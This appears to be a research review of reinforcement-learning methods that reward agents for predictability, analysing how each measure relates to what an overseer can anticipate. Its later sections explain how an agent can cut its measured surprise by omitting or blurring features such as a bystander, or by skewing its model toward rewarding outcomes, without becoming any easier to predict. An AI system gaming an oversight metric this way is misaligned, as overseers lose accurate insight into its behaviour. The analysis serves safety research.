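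Information limits don't always help with unfamiliar conditions either. *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2023) reports that adding a bottleneck to a recurrent policy improved results only where the policy already generalised well. The bottleneck sometimes made results worse in navigation and in controlling a tokamak (a type of fusion reactor), where test conditions differed from training in more complex ways. It was a standard bottleneck without RPC's forecasts, so the result is only indirect evidence about RPC.

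### Why the loss depends on the task

A budget lowers reward when good behaviour needs more information than the budget allows. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) proves a version of this for a simple kind of problem, in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action doesn't affect the next situation. If the agent's information rate is below the entropy of the best action, its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows in proportion to the number of decisions, however long it learns.

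Suppose the corridor robot has to pass each person on the correct side, and left and right are correct equally often. The best action then has an entropy of 1 bit. With a budget of 0.5 bits per meeting, the robot must pick the wrong side at least 11% of the time. If the right-hand side is correct nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the same budget is enough to choose correctly every time.

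Walking differs from this because each situation follows from the last, and RPC penalises only the information its model failed to predict. The penalty therefore depends on how much unpredicted information the robot needs at each step. Control theory sets a minimum for unstable systems. If a small error doubles at every step, no controller can stabilise the system with less than 1 bit per step. If the error takes ten steps to double, the minimum is 0.1 bits per step.

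This probably explains much of the pattern in the table. Once a humanoid starts to topple, it falls faster and faster, and it can fall in any direction. Walker also has two legs, but the simulation confines it to a flat plane, so it can't fall sideways. The number of quantities in the state doesn't predict the loss well. Quadruped Walk has 78 and Humanoid Walk has 67, yet RPC did far better on Quadruped Walk. The need for information also varies within a task. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a walking agent used many more bits each time it touched the ground.

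Having to learn the forecast may itself reduce performance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) rewarded two agents for predictable sequences of actions. One used a neural network that learned to predict the actions, and the other used an off-the-shelf file-compression program. On hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, the agent with the learned predictor earned roughly 75% as much return as the other, although it achieved the best return per bit on five of the eight tasks in the study. They attribute the gap to the network needing some practice before it can predict a new sequence, whereas a compression program recognises repetition immediately. An agent with a learned predictor therefore gets less reward for predictability when it first tries a new behaviour, even if that behaviour would be easy to predict later.

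Saanum and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2021 results for RPC. RPC's penalty starts close to zero, which should weaken the effect. The effect can't fully explain the results on hard tasks, though, because the agent with the compression program scored just 1 on Humanoid Walk when You and colleagues ran it.

### The results since 2021

The original results are from 2021, and both re-runs used RPC as a baseline for a newer method. The re-runs also used simulated robots, so they provide little evidence about whether RPC would work with the much larger networks that now control real robots.

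Other methods cope with missing observations differently. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) describes a system of about 7 million parameters that plans a whole sequence of actions and refines it as observations arrive. When an observation is missing, the robot continues with the plan. The system remained robust on simulated manipulation tasks even when each observation had a 70% chance of being withheld. A designer who only wants a robot to keep working when its sensors fail may therefore not need an information budget.

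## What exactly is being predicted: codes, actions or states

RPC and the two newer methods that used it as a baseline all reward predictability, but they predict different things. RPC predicts the agent's next code, Jarne Ornia and colleagues predict its next state, and You and colleagues predict its actions. An overseer in the corridor wants to know which way the robot will steer and where it will end up. A model can predict very well where the robot will end up after steering a given way and still be no help in predicting which way it will steer.

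### Choices and results

Because RPC's model receives the action as an input, the choice is settled before the model predicts anything. A passer-by has to anticipate both the choice and its result, and the two parts add up:

H(s′ | s) = H(s′ | s, a) + I(a; s′ | s)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty of someone who can see the current state but doesn't know the action. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The second is the uncertainty that comes from the choice of action, to the extent that the choice affects where the robot goes. If the robot tosses a fair coin to pick a side and its wheels never slip, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

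RPC's penalty corresponds to the first term, with codes in place of states. It affects the agent's choices only indirectly, when they depend on new information from its sensors.

A model can predict outcomes without taking the action as an input. *ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to forecast the outcomes of their own actions, and scores each forecast given only the context in which the agent acts. The remaining uncertainty then depends partly on how likely the agent is to take each action. It is at least as large as it would be if the action were known, so the forecast is harder to get right, but it is closer to the one an overseer has to make.

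### The entropy rate of states

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call their method Predictability-Aware RL. They first posted it in November 2023 and revised it four times by June 2025, when *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it. It subtracts the entropy rate of the agent's states from the task reward:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − k h

Here h is the entropy rate and k sets how much it matters. To calculate h, we take the entropy of the next state in each state the agent visits, and average it over a long run. The probabilities of the next state come from averaging over the policy's possible actions:

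P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

This definition counts uncertainty about both the agent's choices and their results, and a passer-by faces both. But it is awkward to train on. The entropy in a state depends on the policy's full distribution over actions there, while standard reinforcement learning requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action taken. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with a surrogate, the entropy of p(s′ | s, a), which treats the action as known.

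Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and the robot skids to the wrong side one time in ten. If it always steers right, a passer-by faces 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which side it will end up on. If it chooses a side by coin toss, it ends up on each side equally often, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The surrogate is 0.47 bits in both cases. On a dry floor the surrogate is zero in both cases, although the passer-by still faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin-tossing robot. The surrogate therefore rewards the robot for finding a dry floor but not for steering consistently.

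Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that in a fully deterministic world, the surrogate is zero for every policy, including those whose true entropy rate is not. They argue that this does no harm, and that it lets the agent look for less uncertain parts of the world without directly discouraging exploration. They also prove that at least one deterministic policy minimises the surrogate, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. The proof uses the fact that the surrogate is never higher than the true rate and equals it when the policy is deterministic.

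The theorem is correct, but it requires a deterministic policy. A later remark in the paper drops this condition and states that any policy with the lowest possible surrogate also has the lowest possible entropy rate. The coin-tossing robot on a dry floor is a counterexample, because its surrogate is zero and its entropy rate is 1 bit per meeting.

The gap matters most when several actions earn the same reward. If passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, the surrogate gives the robot no reason to settle on a side. One version of the method builds on soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for random actions, so during training the robot would do better by choosing a side at random. A designer can remove this randomness after training by always taking the policy's average action, but the average of going left and going right may be going straight ahead.

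The surrogate does have something to penalise when the environment itself is random, as in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' tests with traffic and slippery floors.

### Actions, in advance and in hindsight

A third approach is to predict the actions themselves. The forerunner here is the work of Saanum and colleagues. Their agent with a learned predictor has this reward:

r̃ = r − α[log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log q(aₜ | earlier actions)]

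The predictor q is a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. It sees only the agent's recent actions and has to forecast the next one from them. Saanum and colleagues point out that the agent can benefit either by seeking out situations where its actions repeat or by acting in ways that signal to the predictor what it will do next. Such signals would be very useful to people if they could read them too.

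The trained agents adopted simpler movements. On a walking task, one agent held some of its joint motors at a constant setting and switched others between two extremes. Saanum and colleagues also tested how well the predictor could take over from the agent. The agent chose the first 15 actions of each episode, and the predictor generated the rest without seeing the robot's state. The learned predictor generally earned more reward than simpler alternatives, but on a swimming task it did worse than random actions until it had 25 actions to start from. The test measured reward, not whether the predictor matched what the agent would have done, but it shows that past actions alone can carry useful information about how to continue.

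However, the reward penalises choices that depend on the state in a way that earlier actions don't reveal, not randomness itself. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the predictor's surprisal is 1 bit, but the policy also gave the chosen action a probability of one half, so the two terms in the bracket cancel. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated predictor could learn complicated sequences. They suggest penalising the predictor's complexity as well, which would bring it closer to what a person could follow.

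You and colleagues object that a predictor that ignores the state makes large errors and so can't measure predictability properly. This is a reasonable objection, since a person watching a robot approach a wall doesn't need a long history of its actions to expect it to turn. Their method, Trajectory Entropy RL, therefore uses the agent's codes as well:

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − α H(a₁, …, a_T₋₁ | z₁, …, z_T)

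The entropy term is the uncertainty about the whole sequence of actions for someone who has the whole sequence of codes. As in RPC, a learned network stands in for the unknown true distribution and gives an upper bound. The reward at each step becomes

r* = r(sₜ, aₜ) + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁)

The predictor receives zₜ₊₁, the code for what happened after the action, so it infers the action in hindsight. If that code shows the robot on the left, the predictor can easily work out that the robot steered left, whether the steering was habitual or random.

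Researchers call a model of this kind an inverse dynamics model. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it as one that deduces the action between two consecutive latent states. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) measured how much easier this is than forecasting. They trained a network to infer Minecraft players' keypresses and mouse movements from video frames before and after each action. With 1,962 hours of labelled play, it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. A network that predicted the players' actions from past frames alone needed about 100 times as much data to do equally well. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to the game's mechanics being far simpler than the range of things people do in it.

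Inferring actions in hindsight helps an auditor reconstruct what a robot did from camera footage, but it is unnecessary if the robot logs its actions. According to the survey, inferred actions are also least reliable in unusual situations, which are often the ones under investigation.

Removing the next code from the predictor's inputs would not fully solve the problem. The policy chooses its action from zₜ, so a predictor that also has zₜ could in principle copy the policy. If the policy is deterministic, that predictor could predict its actions perfectly, however erratic the robot looks. In theory, You and colleagues' penalty therefore applies only to random variation in the actions that the next code doesn't reveal. Its effect in practice probably comes from the predictor's limits, because a small network trained alongside a changing policy will learn repetitive movements faster than erratic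 ones.

The penalty's weight, α, is also small. You et al. set it to 0.00001 on most tasks and 0.0001 on Walker Walk. Their agent keeps soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, whose weight starts at 0.1 and adjusts during training. At the start, the bonus for randomness therefore has 1,000 to 10,000 times the weight of the penalty for unpredictable actions.

### A coin and a hidden message

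A passer-by might be unable to predict the corridor robot because it chooses its side at random, or because it chooses based on something the passer-by can't see. Suppose one robot tosses a fair coin at every meeting to choose its side. A second robot exactly follows a message from the control room, which is "left" or "right" equally often. The floor is dry, and each method has a perfect predictor. The table shows how many bits the choice of side adds to each method's penalty.

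| Measure | Coin toss | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| RPC's information cost | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy rate as defined | 1 | 0 |
| Surrogate entropy rate | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from earlier actions, after the refund for randomness | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction from codes before and after the action | 0 | 0 |
| Passer-by's uncertainty | 1 | 1 |

RPC penalises the second robot because its encoder must encode the message. The true entropy rate reflects the coin toss but not the robot's reliance on the message, because the message is part of the state, and anyone who knows the full state can predict the side. (The message's arrival is itself unpredictable, but it would add to the entropy rate even if the robot ignored the message.) The surrogate and the hindsight predictor reflect neither the coin toss nor the reliance on the message.

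These cases are idealised, and a robot could be hard to predict in ways that some of the penalties discourage. But none of the five measures matches the passer-by's uncertainty in both columns, because none is based on what the passer-by can see.

In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) build an observer into the reward. They reward agents that can't communicate freely for actions that help someone else estimate their state. In a simulated aircraft-tracking problem, they found a policy that was easier to track and performed almost as well on its normal task. The observer estimates the agent's state from its past actions, so this isn't a forecast of the next choice either, but the reward does depend on the observer's information instead of the agent's own.

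### The comparison in state space

When Jarne Ornia and colleagues ran RPC with limits of 2 and 5 bits, they also estimated how predictable the robots' states were. They compared RPC with the soft actor-critic version of their own method, with k set to 0.5 or 1, and with DDPG, a standard algorithm with a deterministic policy and no limit on information. The table gives the estimated entropy rates. Lower rates mean the states are more predictable.

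| Task | DDPG | RPC, 5 bits | RPC, 2 bits | Entropy-rate method, k = 0.5 | Entropy-rate method, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.98 | −3.69 | −4.28 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.84 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 4.14 | 1.92 | 1.81 | −0.27 | −0.70 |

The rates are estimated by averaging the logarithms of a network's squared prediction errors, so they can be negative. The network predicts the next state from the current state and the action. On Hopper, the gap in rates means that the typical error was about 14 times smaller with the entropy-rate method at k = 1 than with RPC at 2 bits.

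RPC made the robots' states more predictable than DDPG did on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper it made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.98 and 0.89 is within the variation between runs. A tighter bit budget didn't reliably make states more predictable. HalfCheetah's typical error was about 20% larger with 2 bits than with 5. A low bitrate is therefore a poor guide to how well an overseer can predict where a robot will be.

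The table is not a reliable ranking of the methods, because the entropy-rate method was trained on the quantity the table shows and RPC was not. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison "merely qualitative" for a similar reason. RPC also ran with an identity encoder, which passes the state through unchanged, so the limits of 2 and 5 bits may not be comparable to those in the original experiments.

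With this encoder, the two methods are very similar. RPC's modified reward becomes the task reward plus a weight times log m(s′ | s, a), apart from an encoder term that no longer depends on what the robot does. Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive a reward of the same form for a variant of their own method. The large gaps in the table may therefore come more from how strongly each method weighted prediction errors than from what it predicted. RPC increases its weight only until the agent meets the budget, while the entropy-rate method keeps its weight, k, fixed.

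### What the entropy-rate figures measure

The figures in the table have the same limitation as the surrogate, because the network that produces them receives the action as input. They measure how well the network predicts the results of the robot's movements, not how well anyone could predict which movements the robot will choose.

DDPG's results make this clear. Its policy always takes the same action in the same state. The three tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and so does the DeepMind Control Suite, where Saanum and colleagues note that only the starting state is random. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator has a true entropy rate of zero, because nothing new is uncertain after the start. Yet DDPG had the highest estimated rate on HalfCheetah and Ant. With no randomness in the policy or the simulator, those figures must come from errors in the network's predictions.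 (Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the model's error is small enough.)

An estimate based on model error can still be useful, because jerky movements with many hard impacts are difficult for a network to learn and may be difficult for people too. But the estimate measures how easily a particular network can learn the movements, not how random they are.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested a version of their method built on PPO, another standard algorithm. They trained ten agents per setting and ran each for 50 episodes. The next table gives the average return when the agents always took their policy's average action, with the estimated entropy rate in brackets.

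| Task | PPO alone | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 (0.74) | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,212 (−1.98) |
| Ant | 3,014 (0.52) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 1,218 (−6.44) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,687 (−0.37) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

On HalfCheetah, a moderate penalty made the robot more predictable without reducing its reward. On Walker and Ant, the same penalty reduced the return by over 40%, and the stronger one reduced it by about 60%. The most extreme result was Ant's with k = 0.5, where the typical prediction error fell by a factor of more than 30 and the robot stayed upright for an average of 986 of 1,000 steps. Ant earns about one point per step for staying upright, so a return of 1,218 suggests that it barely moved. Standing still is easy for both people and models to predict, but it isn't the behavior the designer wanted.

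The soft actor-critic version showed a similar trade-off on Hopper. With k = 1 it had the lowest entropy rate, but it scored 1,557 and fell after 479 steps on average. With k = 0.5 it scored 2,645, and its entropy rate was almost as low.

When the PPO agents instead sampled their actions at random from the policy, the rates rose, but not by much (from 0.52 to 0.80 for PPO alone on Ant). Someone trying to forecast the robot's next action would have faced a good deal of randomness where before there was none. The network received the sampled actions as inputs, so the rates rose only because the results of those actions were somewhat harder to predict.

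Jarne Ornia and colleagues provide some evidence of predictability that doesn't depend on knowing the actions. They ran trained agents for ten episodes and plotted the height and angle of each robot's body. Agents trained with the entropy-rate penalty followed more tightly clustered paths than ordinary PPO agents, and in Walker and Ant these paths stayed within a small part of the range that the PPO agents covered. An observer could use this regularity to guess where the robot would be, even without the agent's model.

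### The file-size test

You and colleagues measured predictability by file compression, an idea they took from Saanum and colleagues. They recorded the states and actions of trained agents on five tasks, rounded every number to one decimal place, and compressed the files with bzip2. Each method had 20 runs per task, with 30 recorded episodes per run. They left out the H1 humanoid because its episodes vary in length, which would affect the file size. Trajectory Entropy RL produced the smallest files on average, ahead of RPC, plain soft actor-critic, and the compression-based method of Saanum and colleagues.

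This test has an advantage over the entropy-rate estimates because the compression program has no access to the agent's policy, codes or model, and has to store the actions as well as their results. If a robot makes 1,000 choices by tossing a fair coin, no lossless program can reliably record them in fewer than 1,000 bits. The coin tosses that the training penalties miss would therefore make the file larger.

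However, the program works on a complete recording, so it doesn't test forecasting, and what it compresses easily may differ from what people easily anticipate. A long, intricate routine compresses well if it repeats exactly, even if no one could memorise it. A robot that gradually slows down is easy to follow by eye, but it produces a stream of new numbers that compresses poorly. Rounding removes small variations, which is sensible for a person watching from a distance but not for one standing within reach of the robot's arm.

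It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the reward for predictable actions. On Walker Walk, You and colleagues varied the reward's weight, α. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the file size by only 2%, while raising it to 0.01 halved the file size. But they report scores for this task only at 0.0001, and for the other tasks at 0.00001, so we don't know whether an agent with files half the size would still walk well.

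With such small weights, some of the difference in file size may reflect better walking. Saanum and colleagues found that a walking robot's actions become more compressible as it learns, because a good gait repeats. The agents that You and colleagues trained scored higher than the others on all five tasks, so they would probably have produced smaller files on some of them anyway. The bias can also go the other way, since a robot lying still after a fall produces a very small file. Comparing agents with equal scores would separate the effect of predictability from the effect of skill.

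## How the agent can lower its surprise by distorting its model

RPC calculates its information penalty from the agent's own codes, so training can lower the penalty by changing the codes or the model, even if the robot moves exactly as before. Such model distortion reduces prediction error without making the behaviour easier to predict from outside. Scoring the robot's recorded movements with a file-compression program avoids this, because the robot can improve that score only by moving differently.

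### Why the information cost allows distortion

The argument has three premises:

1. The information cost compares two learned distributions, the encoder's distribution over the next code and the model's forecast of it. Training adjusts both, and neither has to match anything outside the agent.
2. The cost is zero if the encoder ignores the observation. When every scene gets the same distribution over codes, the model can forecast it perfectly.
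3. Only the task reward pushes back, through the critic's estimates.

Training gives the agent no incentive to keep a feature that never affects the reward, however much that feature matters to an overseer. Eysenbach and colleagues define the value of information as the extra reward an optimal agent could earn by observing a code instead of predicting it. They expect such an agent to observe the code only when this value exceeds the penalty for doing so. A feature with no effect on reward has a value of zero, which is below any penalty.

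Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with a patient on crutches. The robot loses 10 points for a collision, but the patient always hears it coming and steps back against the wall, so the robot earns the same reward whether or not its code records the patient. If the patient is there on one trip in 20, at random, recording this takes 0.29 bits per trip. Without those bits, the robot still drives the same route at the same speed. An overseer who saw the number of bits fall might conclude that the robot had become more predictable, but the patient would notice no difference. Leaving the patient out of the code becomes dangerous if the patient ever fails to hear the robot.

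The strength of this pressure depends on the agent's bit limit. If the agent is well under the limit, RPC lowers the penalty per bit, and the agent loses almost nothing by keeping the patient in the code. If the limit is tight, every bit used for the patient is one the agent can't use for something that earns reward.

The argument shows that training can make the encoder ignore the patient, but not that it will. The robot also has to avoid people who don't step aside, and an encoder that detects people in general will detect the patient too. The encoder would have to learn to tell the patient apart from everyone else before it could save bits by leaving the patient out.

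### Omitting, blurring and shrinking

The encoder can omit the patient by giving the same code to a corridor with the patient and one without. It can also blur the difference by adding more random noise to both codes. When the encoder's and the model's normal distributions for a number in the code have equal standard deviations, the cost of that number in bits is

d² / (2σ² ln 2)

where d is the distance between the means and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model forecasts an empty corridor, and the encoder's mean for a corridor with the patient is 3 units away. The table shows what happens to the cost when the codes change. The last column shows how often someone who saw one sampled code could tell which of the two distributions it came from, if both were equally likely.

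| Change to the codes | Distance between means | Standard deviation | Information cost | Squared distance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 6.5 bits | 9 | 93% |
| Omit the patient | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 50% |
| Blur | 3 | 10 | 0.065 bits | 9 | 56% |
| Shrink everything tenfold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.5 bits | 0.09 | 93% |

Blurring cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 because the code now carries almost no information about the patient. If the encoder copied the blurred number into all 50 positions of the code, the policy could recover much of the information by averaging, but the penalties would add up to about 3.2 bits. The penalty is therefore a good measure of how much new information the code carries.

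Eysenbach and colleagues keep the standard deviations between 0.1 and 10 and the means between −30 and 30. This limits blurring but doesn't prevent omission, because two means can still be equal.

Dividing the codes and forecasts by ten doesn't lower the agent's surprise, because the distance and the noise shrink together. The same is true of any reversible change applied to both the codes and the forecasts. If only the means shrink and the noise stays at 1, surprise does fall, but this is blurring again and loses the same information.

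Under a squared-error loss, by contrast, shrinking cuts the error by a factor of 100 and loses nothing. The entropy-rate estimates of Jarne Ornia and colleagues are logarithms of squared errors, so shrinking would lower them too if their model predicted learned codes. But their model predicts states, whose scale the agent can't change.

### An encoder that favours high returns

The encoder doesn't drop features at random. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the best encoder for a given model and policy:

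φ*(z | s) = m(z | previous z, previous a) × e^Q(s, z) / total

Here Q(s, z) is the expected return if the policy acts on code z when the true state is s, and the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The encoder starts from the model's forecast and gives more weight to codes that lead to higher returns. The formula sets λ, the penalty per unit of information, to 1. For other values the exponent becomes Q/λ, so a high λ keeps the encoder close to the forecast and a low λ lets the returns dominate.

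Suppose the robot has two codes, one that makes the policy drive on and one that makes it brake, and the model gives "drive on" a probability of 0.9. If someone is in the way and won't move, driving on might lead to a return of 0 and braking to a return of 5. The best encoder then chooses "brake" with probability 0.94, even though the model gave it only 0.1.

If the patient is there instead, driving on gives a return of 6 and braking gives 5, because braking wastes time. The encoder chooses "drive on" with probability 0.96. An empty corridor has the same two returns and so gets the same probabilities, so the code does not distinguish a corridor with the patient in it from an empty one.

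The model then retrains to match the encoder. If the robot meets only empty corridors and people who step aside, each round of this multiplies the odds of "drive on" by about 2.7. After three rounds, the probability of "drive on" is over 99% and the information penalty is close to zero. The forecasts are accurate, but they predict which action is rewarding, so an investigator who labelled the first code "corridor clear" would misread it.

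### A model that favours good outcomes

In RPC, the model learns to predict whatever codes the encoder produces. Some related methods also train the model itself to raise the agent's return. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, start from a common complaint about model-based reinforcement learning, that designers train the model for accuracy and the policy for reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. They train both on a single objective instead. The policy learns inside the model's simulation, where it receives the reward

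r̃ = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log p(s′ | s, a) − log q(s′ | s, a) + constant

Here p is the true probability of the next state, and q is the probability the model assigns to it. The difference between the two logarithms penalises transitions that the model makes more likely than they really are. The true probabilities are unknown, so a classifier estimates the difference by learning to tell real transitions from simulated ones. If all rewards are positive and the classifier is perfect, the discounted sum of these modified rewards never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, for any model and policy.

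This guarantee doesn't make the best model an accurate one. The optimum in the paper is

q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / total

where τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its return. A trajectory with twice the return gets twice the weight.

For example, suppose a person ahead of the robot steps left or right with equal probability, and the robot's return is 3 if they step left and 1 if they step right. The optimal model gives "left" a probability of 0.75. With the true probabilities, the objective would be 0.55, the average logarithm of the return. With the tilted ones it rises to 0.69, the logarithm of the true average return of 2. The objective doesn't exaggerate the return, because its penalty cancels the model's optimism. An overseer who relied on the model's forecasts without the penalty would expect an average return of 2.5 and face an extra 0.21 bits of surprise per encounter.

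The paper gives this formula for its main objective, but its proof is for a more complicated version with a learned discount, the one used in the example above. The conclusion still holds, because for a single step, the training objective leads to a model that multiplies the true probability of each next state by e^V(s′), where V is the estimated value of that state. This has the same form as RPC's best encoder. The optimum generally matches the true dynamics only when the world is deterministic, because then there is only one possible next state and nothing to reweight.

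Experiments showed this distortion. In a ten-by-ten grid, random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability, but the learned model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. The agent learned faster than one with a perfect model, probably because the optimism helped it explore. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. The simulation is deterministic, so in theory the model should have been exact. *Mismatched No More* attributes the error to the network's limited capacity, which makes a deterministic world look random and leaves room for optimism.

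For the robot tasks, the researchers removed the penalty from the policy's reward because it hurt performance. This left the policy training in an optimistic model without the term that corrects for the optimism. On three locomotion tasks, it still did about as well as a leading method with an ordinary model. A policy can therefore perform well with a distorted model, and in that case the task reward does little to correct the distortion.

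Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to learned codes in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, training the encoder, model and policy on a shared objective. In theory, the best model of the codes again favours trajectories with high rewards, but the effect seems weak in practice. Removing the term that rewards the encoder for high-value codes hardly changed performance, whereas removing the term that keeps codes and forecasts consistent hurt it badly. They suggest that the critic's overestimates may already supply the optimism. Another possible reason is that their simulated robots follow nearly deterministic physics, which gives the ideal model much less to reweight than a corridor full of people would.

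### Why codes collapse, and what prevents it

The most extreme distortion is representational collapse, where the encoder gives every observation the same code. It is a familiar problem in self-predictive representation learning, which trains an encoder by making its codes predict its own next codes. These methods use prediction to learn useful features and don't usually reward the policy for being predictable. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study the basic loss:

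‖P(Φ(x)) − Φ(y)‖²

Here Φ is the encoder, x and y are successive states, and P predicts the next code from the current one. If Φ gives every state the same code, the loss is zero and the code contains no information. Yet many methods of this kind learn useful codes.

Tang and colleagues trace this to two aspects of the training. The predictor learns faster than the encoder, so it stays close to the best predictor for the current codes. The encoder's updates also treat the next code as a fixed target, a technique called stop-gradient. An update can change the current code to make the next one easier to predict, but it can't move the next code toward the prediction. They prove that under these conditions the covariance matrix of the codes stays constant during training, so two features that start out different can't merge.

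The researchers tested this on 100 small, randomly generated environments with two features per code. The features stayed distinct when both conditions held, but started to merge when the researchers either let the encoder move the target or added noise to the predictor. The proof assumes a fixed policy, no reward and linear codes. *Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the proofs for frozen targets cover only linear encoders.

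RPC trains its encoder to move each new code towards the model's forecast, which a stop-gradient would prevent. The task reward protects it from total collapse, together with the rule that lowers the penalty per bit when the agent uses fewer bits than its limit.

An encoder that gives every input the same code makes the next code trivial to predict, so training needs a second condition to rule this out. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a code predicts its own successor and also determines the correct value of every action, it contains enough information to predict the expected reward.

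They also rank codes by how much they must contain. A code that predicts the next observation and the reward also predicts its own next code. A code that predicts its own next code and the reward is enough to calculate the best possible return. Neither statement holds in reverse. A robot's code can therefore predict its own next code and support perfect decisions about the robot's reward, yet be unable to predict whether the next camera image will show a patient.

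### Safeguards in recent world models

Many recent world models predict codes instead of images. They usually use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes the present and the future and predicts the future's code from the present's. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes two advantages: the model needn't use capacity on texture and lighting, and it discards what it can't predict. The second is also a drawback for an overseer, because a person who moves unpredictably may be the most important thing in a corridor.

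*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes earlier JEPA methods as highly prone to collapse. Designers have several ways to prevent it:

- They can freeze an encoder that was trained beforehand on other images. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) notes that this limits how well the code can adapt to the task.
- They can add penalties for codes that vary too little or whose numbers duplicate each other. These involve several sensitive settings.
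- They can push the overall distribution of codes towards a normal distribution. *LeWorldModel* does this with a single extra loss term, and trains a model of 15 million parameters directly from pixels.
- They can require the codes to reveal which action the agent took. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that uses this requirement in place of the normal distribution.

These safeguards prevent total collapse but not the selective loss of information. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that penalties on the overall spread of codes can't detect whether a particular kind of information is missing. An encoder that recorded the posters on the corridor walls and the time of day, but no people, would still produce codes varied enough to satisfy any such penalty. Prediction losses even reward recording the posters, because they stay in place and so make the next code easier to predict.

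A model can also omit the physical effects of the agent's actions, a problem Qiao and colleagues studied. In a navigation task, they compared how far apart a model placed the results of different actions with how far apart the results really were. The rank correlation was only 0.35 for LeWorldModel, although its codes had not collapsed. It rose to 0.53 when they added a loss for recovering the action and trained the model to give consistent predictions from clean and noisy images. In a pushing task with noisy images, the success rate rose from 15.3% to 81.5%.

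However, being able to recover the action from the code wouldn't ensure that the code includes the patient. The walls sliding past the camera are enough to show how the robot moved, so the code can reveal the action without including anyone in the corridor. Judging from this work, a safeguard protects the information it tests for, so an overseer who cares about bystanders would need one that tests for them.

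### Fitting the model to recorded states

One remedy is to train the model separately, without an objective it shares with the agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train theirs to minimize the squared error in predicting the next recorded state. They begin with data from a random policy, before the agent starts to learn, and then draw on a buffer of past experience. Forecasting high rewards does not lower the model's training loss, and there is no learned encoder that could omit or blur information. They estimate entropy by comparing each forecast with the state that actually followed, so a confident but wrong forecast raises the estimate.

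The agent's estimate of its own predictability is still only as good as the model. Jarne Ornia and colleagues bound the error for a world with a finite number of states, |X|. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then the model's estimate of the surrogate entropy is off by at most

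K(ε) = ε log|X| − ε log ε

The bound shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect. The proof uses the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance, so the bound should be K(2ε). With 1,000 states, this corrected bound is 0.31 bits when ε is 0.01 and 2.5 bits when ε is 0.1. A bound of 2.5 bits is too loose to distinguish a robot that always passes on the right from one that tosses a coin. The simulated robots in the experiments have continuous states, so |X| is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

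The model is also hard to make accurate for every state and action, because an agent gathers most of its data in the places it goes. Suppose the model is inaccurate at a busy junction early in training and estimates high entropy there. The robot learns to avoid the junction, so it collects little further data that could correct the model. If the model wrongly treats a junction as predictable, the robot goes there and collects data that reveals the errors.

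A single policy needs only a weaker bound. Because K is concave, a small average error over the situations the policy visits is enough to estimate its surrogate entropy rate. With that accuracy, an overseer can describe the robot's normal routine, but can't know what to expect when building work closes the usual corridor and the robot has to use the junction.

### Fixed encoders, reconstruction and outside predictors

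A fixed encoder prevents omission and blurring during training, even if the model still predicts codes. But fixing the encoder can lower reward. RPC scored low on HalfCheetah when its encoder passed the state through unchanged, which suggests that some of its performance at low bitrates depends on being able to discard information.

A frozen image encoder may miss details such as crutches, but training can't remove the details it does capture just because they increase the agent's surprise. Before training begins, an overseer could test whether the encoder detects people, and the result would still hold afterwards. However, the agent is also penalized for surprises that nobody cares about, such as a flickering light.

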